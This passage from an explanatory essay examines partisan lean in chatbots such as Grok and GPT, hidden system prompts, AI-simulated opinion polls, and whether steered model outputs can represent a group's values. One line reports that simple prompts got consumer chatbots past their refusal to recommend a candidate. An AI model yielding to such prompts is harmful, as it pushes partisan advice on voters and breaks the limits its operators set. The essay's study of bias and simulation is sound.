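Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared, so it probably came from the pages Grok had found, which often included a Christian conservative voter guide and posts on X. GPT's preference for Democrats mostly remained, and Parikh attributes it to the model's weights. But each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that he could neither see nor remove. If those tokens affect what Grok searches for, xAI's instructions could still have caused the Republican preference. Testing through the API therefore no longer guarantees that the company's own prompt is absent.

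OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer versions of both chatbots did decline to recommend a candidate when asked the same question, although Parikh says simple prompts got around this. As in Röttger and colleagues' experiments, requiring a single answer revealed a lean that doesn't appear when the consumer versions are asked the same question.

### Developers' own measurements

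In Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, an OpenAI spokesperson says that the company also tests for political bias itself, using hundreds of prompts and real user traffic, and detects it in fewer than 0.01% of responses. A few hundred prompts can't establish a rate of one in 10,000, so the figure presumably comes from the traffic, most of which is unlikely to be about politics. If one response in 100 were political, a rate of 0.01% overall could mean 1% of the political responses.

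*The Washington Post* got a very different result in June 2026. *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, reports that 80% of ChatGPT's answers leaned left and 3% leaned right. Grok's answers were split most evenly between left and right, at 40% and 33%. Gemini gave balanced answers 93% of the time. The article's percentages are all close to multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per chatbot, so a single answer would change a result by about 3 points. The two tests also measured different things, since an answer that leans left on a chosen policy question does not necessarily count as bias under OpenAI's definition.

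xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI. As evidence, Musk posted screenshots of questions such as whether America is on stolen land, to which Grok answered "no" and ChatGPT "yes". This evidence was weaker than either test, because a few hand-picked questions with one answer each can't show how a model usually responds.

OpenAI's figure is a single rate for its own products, so it is of little use to a business that writes its own system prompt. That business would need to know how much the rate rises under a partisan prompt, or under one like Grok's that only asks for a livelier tone. Samway and colleagues' test of two opposing system prompts shows that outsiders can measure the effect of a partisan prompt.

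### A simulated majority in the news

The prompt can be even harder to see in commercial polls, because readers may not know that a language model was involved. On 19 March 2026, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI, had produced the findings without interviewing anyone. Axios later revised the text to describe Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and added an editor's note about the change. The corrected sentence still presents the result as a fact about what people think.

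Aaru's client was Heartland Forward, a policy organisation in Arkansas, whose *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. Majorities this small mean little unless the method is very accurate. If Aaru's simulation had an error like the 12-point average for Pew's digital twins, the true figure for physicians could easily be 41% or 65%.

The document explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals, but it attributes the results to "Americans" and "respondents". For example, nearly 60% of respondents report that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated people have had no such experience, so the figure can only be an estimate of how common it is. Heartland Forward's press release describes the method as "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", which a hurried reader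 could easily mistake for a survey of real adults. Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) credited the organisation with the finding that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, without mentioning the simulation.

The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, an essay by Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht, describes the Axios findings as "made up". That is too strong if it means a simulation can't be right, since a forecast can be accurate without interviews. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) makes a more careful case. FiftyPlusOne, which averages American polls, accepts that simulations may come close to real opinion but excludes them from its averages. Averaging works because pollsters make partly different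 mistakes, whereas simulations tend to share mistakes because they rely on similar text and sometimes on the same earlier polls.

### Aaru's record and the 2026 Senate races

Aaru's founders say their method is more accurate than polling. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) describes how, in 2024, Aaru used census data to simulate a voting district with about 5,000 AI agents, each of which had hundreds of personal traits and kept reading the news online. A poll took at most 90 seconds and cost less than a tenth as much as a human survey. Aaru's prediction for a New York congressional primary that June was within 371 votes of the result. Co-founder Cam Fink argued that human polls have serious problems of their own, because pollsters never know whether people are telling the truth.

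One accurate forecast is weak evidence, especially if the company that made it chooses which results to publicise. On the eve of the 2024 presidential election, Aaru's simulation had Kamala Harris narrowly winning, according to Weatherby and Recht. Many human polls also showed a close race, so this miss doesn't prove that the method is worse than polling. A fair comparison needs many races and forecasts that nobody can change afterwards.

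Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tests synthetic polls in 14 competitive races. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed statistical model of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. GPT-6 Sol estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. The researchers froze the resulting forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the day of the freeze. Both forecast the margin between the two parties' vote shares.

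| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without that lean (calculated) | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from a standard formula:

(typical error)² = (average error)² + (spread of the errors)²

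With the shared lean towards Republicans removed, the synthetic forecasts are only about a point worse than the polls, so they captured differences between states nearly as well. The test covers only 14 races, all with the same winner, which is too few to show that polls would beat this method every time, but it contradicts the claim that simulation had already made polls obsolete.

An 8.3-point error in the margin means an error of only about 4 points in each party's share, much less than the 12-point average error for Pew's twins. But voting is easier to predict than most opinions, especially for a simulation that starts from real election results. The synthetic respondents were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also less accurate for independents in Argyle and colleagues' study. The simulation understated the differences between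 demographic groups, although it usually got their direction right.

The 2026 polls were an undemanding standard. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) calculates that Democrats beat the final averages by 3.5 points, the fourth-largest miss since 1998. He attributes the miss to pollsters' models of who will vote, and thinks the models that relied most on past voting did worst. The synthetic forecasts may have leaned Republican for a similar reason, because their personas came from a population adjusted to match the 2024 result.

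The people who ran the test have an interest in its outcome. Verasight, which sells human surveys, has advertised how close its own 2026 polls came to the House vote. Morris, who co-wrote the Senate report, uses the company's data for his polls. The researchers also built the synthetic forecasts themselves, and a company like Aaru might have done better with its own system. But anyone can check the forecasts against the election results, which makes this test harder to slant than a comparison with an unpublished survey.

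As with Pew's twins, a correction measured once may not fit the next forecast. FiftyPlusOne cites a comparison with 2024 campaign polls in which every model overestimated Harris's favourability, often by a lot. The synthetic Senate forecasts of 2026, however, were too favourable to Republicans.

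## Whether a steered output can count as a group's values

Axios presented the output of a simulation as something people think about their doctors. A reader who treats such an output as showing what a group values is relying on an argument with five premises. With Ohio farmers as the group, they are:

1. The model's training text contains what Ohio farmers say.
2. A prompt that names Ohio farmers selects that part of the text.
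3. The model's answers therefore match the answers that Ohio farmers give.
4. Answers that match the farmers' own answers express the farmers' values.
5. A match on the questions researchers have tested also holds for questions they haven't tested.

If all five premises are true, a pollster can put a new question to the model and learn what farmers value without talking to any farmers. The premises about training text, selection, matching and untested questions are empirical, so researchers can check them by studying texts, models and people. The fifth, that matching answers express values, depends mostly on what a value is, which more polling can't settle.

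### What farmers write and what the prompt selects

Many people leave no text for a model to learn from. Wang and colleagues point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and that some cultures value spoken traditions over written ones. Online text is also a skewed record of the people who do write. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* defends simulation but concedes that it reflects what people say on the internet, not what they do in the real world.

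A poll can represent farmers with a few hundred respondents if they are typical. The training text probably includes posts by more farmers than that, but those who post about politics may differ from those who don't, and the text doesn't show by how much. News reports and novels also describe farmers who never post, but they contain what other people write about farmers, so counting them weakens the case that a steered output expresses farmers' own values.

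The prompt has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that naming a group can produce answers closer to outsiders' writing than to members'. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* suggests that post-training may make this worse. A model rewarded for pleasing people may treat the group's name as a clue to what the user wants to read, and fall back on the group's most common type. The paper recommends adding more about a real person to the prompt, such as an interview, emails or social media posts. Park and colleagues' interviews did make digital twins more accurate. But much of the information then comes from the farmer's own words in the prompt, so the improvement is weaker evidence of what the group's name can select.

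Neither objection shows that the answers are wrong. A model could still match the farmers' answers by drawing on, for instance, a published poll or text about older rural voters in general. Problems with the training text and the prompt are reasons a model might fail, but finding out whether it does requires comparing its answers with those of real farmers.

### Matches on tested and untested questions

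Models often come close to a group's average answer in polls, especially when answers follow party lines, but they do worse on the spread of answers and the correlations between them. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* replies that most studies have used only a small fraction of the methods that could improve accuracy. Some of its best evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Such experiments measure how much a message or other treatment changes people's answers on average. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, or 0.91 after adjusting for sampling error, compared with an adjusted 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 can't have memorised, its adjusted correlation was 0.94.

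This is strong evidence that a model can predict how people respond, but it is less relevant to what a particular group values. GPT-4 was poor at predicting how the effects differed between demographic groups, such as men and women. A claim about farmers' values has to be right about how farmers differ from other people.

Untested questions are a bigger problem for simulations than for human polls, because a pollster who wants farmers' views on something new can ask them. Models have had mixed results on new topics. Kozlowski and colleagues had GPT-3, whose training data predates the COVID-19 pandemic, answer as liberals and conservatives. It produced the views that the two sides later took on vaccine mandates, masks and lockdowns. Brand and colleagues asked models how much people would pay for new product features, such as unusual flavours of toothpaste. The models did badly, even after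 training on survey data about common flavours.

One plausible explanation is that pandemic rules revived an old dispute about government and personal freedom that appears often in GPT-3's training text, while there is no such dispute about toothpaste. A pollster would have to guess whether a new question is more like the pandemic case or the toothpaste case.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* gives a further reason for doubt, which it calls alienness. A model may match people's answers through a process very different from theirs, so the match may fail in cases nobody has checked. On personality questionnaires, for example, models reproduced broad patterns but did worse on individual items, and the correlations between personality traits were much larger than in people.

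The paper predicts that models will become more humanlike. It cites Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments, whose activations predict people's brain scans better than the original Llama's do. This is weak evidence, because two systems can have related activity and still work differently. Its advice to register a simulation's predictions before collecting the human data is more convincing, much as Verasight later finalized its Senate forecasts before the election.

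### Survey answers and values

A survey answer is a person's response to one question wording on one day, whereas a value is a lasting commitment about what matters that guides many decisions and gives the person reasons for them.

The same answer can come from different values. One farmer may oppose rent control because he thinks owners should be free to do as they like with their property, and another because she thinks it leaves fewer homes for poor tenants. People with the same value can also give different answers. A neighbour who cares just as much about poor tenants may support rent control because he expects it to keep them housed.

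Defenders can reply that researchers infer values from many answers, not one. Someone who objects to rent control, zoning rules and inheritance tax probably does care about property rights, and researchers use surveys of values to look for patterns like this. This is a good reply, but it depends on the correlations between answers, which simulations reproduce poorly.

Polls of real people can also fail to capture a group's values, because some people make up their answers on the spot. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans were asked the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers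 did, but both predicted them about equally well. Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on the issue and answered more or less at random.

John Zaller offered a milder explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have several considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment. A news story or an earlier question can therefore change the answer. On this account, the answer reflects something real about the person, but not a settled view they held before the interview.

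In an invented example, 30 of 100 farmers firmly support a policy, 10 firmly oppose it, and the other 60 have no view and pick yes or no at random. In a second group of 100, 60 firmly support the policy and 40 firmly oppose it. A poll would find about 60% support in both groups, and a model that outputs "yes" 60% of the time would match both, even though the second group has twice as many firm supporters. Asking the same people again would reveal the difference, since about 70 farmers in the first group and all 100 in the second would repeat their answers.

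Repeating a simulation is less informative. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a survey on plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran in three weekly waves, with human samples and with synthetic respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The best method of generating synthetic respondents had a consistency pass rate of 0.86 across the waves, compared with 0.87 for the human samples. But average agreement with human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. These figures compare whole samples and don't track individuals, but they show that a simulation can repeat the same error every week.

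Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts a quantity that doesn't exist yet, such as a count of ballots, and a forecaster can get it right without talking to voters. A measurement must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified. Recht doubts that opinion polls clearly meet this condition, because a survey doesn't show what a "yes" means. Researchers also need a theory of how that answer relates to other things people think and do.

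Recht calls language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic disagreements are about measurement and interpretation. On this view, a simulated poll on rent control is a forecast of what a real poll would find. The forecast may be good, but every doubt about what the real poll measures also applies to it, and it has errors of its own.

Even with these doubts, simulated polls are weaker than real ones. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a reply to an earlier article by Recht and Leif Weatherby, defends surveys as good but imperfect and attributes their remaining errors to real difficulties. Even a made-up answer to a real poll comes from a member of the group, and the interviewer can ask how sure that person is. Pew's twins rarely said they weren't sure, so asking them would probably reveal less.

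### A model that gets every answer right

Suppose a model could predict every Ohio farmer's answer to any question in any wording, including the answers farmers make up and the ones they later change. No existing model comes close, but by imagining one we can set aside the empirical objections and consider only the claim that matching answers express values.

There is a good case that such a model would show the farmers' values. It would contain all the information that a poll could collect, so if polls reveal anything about values, it would too. It could be more useful than a poll, because a researcher could try fifty wordings on the same simulated farmer, who wouldn't get tired or remember the earlier ones. If he would oppose rent control under all fifty wordings, and at some disadvantage to himself, he probably has a value that explains it, but he probably doesn't if a synonym would change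 his answer.

However, the researcher has to draw that conclusion. The model's answer on rent control doesn't show whether the farmer has thought about the issue for years or would make something up. Asking the model for reasons helps only as much as asking the farmer would, since the model would predict the reasons he would state, including any excuses.

The model has therefore forecast the farmers' answers, and its forecasts are as good evidence of their values as their answers would be. But the farmers haven't expressed anything. A woman who can predict every vote her husband will cast knows a lot about his values, but her predictions don't count as his votes. Correctly predicting that a farmer would say "I oppose this" doesn't commit him to that position, whereas if he says it himself, other people can ask him to justify it and he can take it back.

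Nobody could know the model was still perfect without continuing to ask farmers, since past correct predictions don't guarantee that the next will be correct. There might also be pressure to stop asking. Wang and colleagues cite a warning that once predictions are easy to get, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly burdensome. They think such concerns would remain even if models overcame their technical limitations.

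### Prediction, portrayal and speech on a group's behalf

The same output can serve as a prediction about a group, a portrayal of it, or speech on its behalf, and each use has a different test:

| Use | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "About 60% of Ohio farmers would oppose this law" | Farmers give those answers when someone asks them |
| Portrayal | A speech against the law in the voice of an Ohio farmer | The speech describes farmers accurately |
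| Speech on the group's behalf | "We, the farmers of Ohio, oppose this law" | The farmers gave the speaker authority and can correct what it says |

A persona prompt such as "You are a retired farmer from Ohio" calls for a portrayal. When a pollster reports a percentage based on a thousand portrayals, that percentage is a prediction. Researchers can also ask the model directly to forecast how farmers will answer. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* tentatively predicts that such forecasting prompts will gain an advantage over role play as post-training becomes heavier. Forecasting prompts also make it clearer that the output is a prediction.

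A portrayal that avoids a stereotype isn't always more accurate. The same paper notes that 90% of Fortune 500 executives are men, so a simulation with equal numbers of male and female executives would be less accurate than one that follows the stereotype. But most American pharmacists are now women, so simulating mainly male pharmacists would be both stereotyped and inaccurate.

Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* uses a trial to distinguish portraying people from acting for them. A lawyer represents her client before the court, which is a relation between two parties. She also represents him as an innocent bystander, and this relation has a third part, the description. Someone can portray the client without acting for him, as the prosecutor does in portraying him as guilty. Likewise, a model that writes in a farmer's voice portrays farmers, but even a good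 portrayal doesn't make the model their representative.

The standard account of what it takes to represent a group, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, comes from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin separates resembling a group from having the authority to act for it. Resemblance depends on shared features, interests or experiences. Authority depends on how the representative got the position and whether the group can hold them to account, for example at the next election. A lawyer who has never farmed can therefore represent a farming district in Congress, and having exactly average opinions isn't enough to make a farmer the district's representative.

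A simulation of farmers can at best resemble them, since they neither chose it nor can remove it. Suppose instead that a farmers' union adopts a chatbot as its spokesman, votes on what it may say, and can switch it off. The chatbot's statements would count as the union's, as a human press officer's would, even if they matched the members' opinions less closely than a good simulation would.

Pitkin's focus on formal authority may be too narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can turn someone into a group's informal representative by treating that person's statements as the group's or relying on them to learn what the group wants. This can happen without the person's knowledge or against their will. Salkin doesn't regard this as authorisation, because the person gains influence over the audience whether or not the group has agreed.

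A legislator who consults farmers simulated by a chatbot, instead of inviting real ones, lets the chatbot's output influence a decision that affects real farmers. Those farmers may never see the output, so they may have no chance to object to it.

Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for others, and by what criteria, especially when they are unlike the speaker or less privileged. Wang and colleagues describe how this can harm disabled people. Many autistic people want accommodations and less stigma, but relatives and carers who spoke for them have often asked for medical treatment instead. Researchers have also used blindfolded sighted people in place of blind people, although the two groups behave differently. These harms would matter less if outsiders always described a group correctly, but the group would still have no control over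 what the outsiders said.

Who is speaking also matters more for some questions than for others. For a survey question about what it is like to be blind in America, Wang and colleagues consider any blind person's answer valid because a blind person gave it. A simulated answer can't have that authority, even if it uses the same words. Who answers matters less when the task is to judge whether a message is offensive, and the researchers accept that a model may replace people in some tasks of this kind.

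Belonging to a group doesn't by itself make someone its spokesman. According to an article from Stanford University, Salkin is concerned about arguments that members represent a group better because they know more about it. Such arguments may imply that all members share an essential identity, and they can place an unfair burden of explanation on members of marginalised groups. So even if a prompt selected only text by farmers, the result wouldn't be a statement by farmers as a group.

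Supporters of simulation can accept all of this. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* says that most researchers in the field don't want models to replace human participants completely. It argues that simulations can produce useful data. To do so, they need to predict well, but they don't need the authority to speak for anyone.

### Role play and the model's own stance

Even if a model's statement against rent control isn't the farmers' statement, it need not be the model's own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that it is better to describe a chatbot as playing a character. The character can have beliefs and goals, as a character in a play does, without the model having them. On this view, a model that opposes rent control as a farmer and supports it as a tenant hasn't changed its mind or lied.

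They add that the model keeps many possible characters open at once, so comparing it to an actor who has studied one part is not quite right. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object and a person tries to guess it. The chatbot doesn't commit to an object unless it writes one down somewhere, and only produces answers that fit the earlier ones. If the player asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

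When a pollster asks a simulated farmer about rent control, the persona prompt leaves many farmers possible, some for the policy and some against, and the sampled answer rules some of them out. This looks a little like Zaller's account of people who form an opinion when someone asks for one. But a real farmer's memories and interests outlast the interview, whereas only the model's general tendencies remain after a conversation with the simulated farmer.

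Shanahan and colleagues suggest a behavioural test for whether a false statement comes from information in the model's weights or is made up. When the model generates the reply many times, made-up replies vary widely in meaning, while replies based on stored information stay much the same. But the test can't show whether a group agrees. Pew's twins, for example, were almost unanimous on some questions that divided real adults.

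The role-play account applies less clearly to current chatbots, which have had post-training. Shanahan and colleagues focus on models without it, which they say have no "true authentic voice" behind the characters. They acknowledge that post-training may start to break down the distinction between the model and the characters it plays. A default stance that persists across many prompts and conversations is a tendency of the model, even if the assistant expressing it is also a character.

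Calling an output role play doesn't excuse the people who use it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who loses money to a deceptive chatbot gains little from learning that it was playing a part. The same applies if a company's simulated farmers persuade a legislature to cut a subsidy. The company that wrote the prompt and the people who presented the output as the farmers' view are responsible for it, since the model has no stake in the policy and the real farmers never made the statement.
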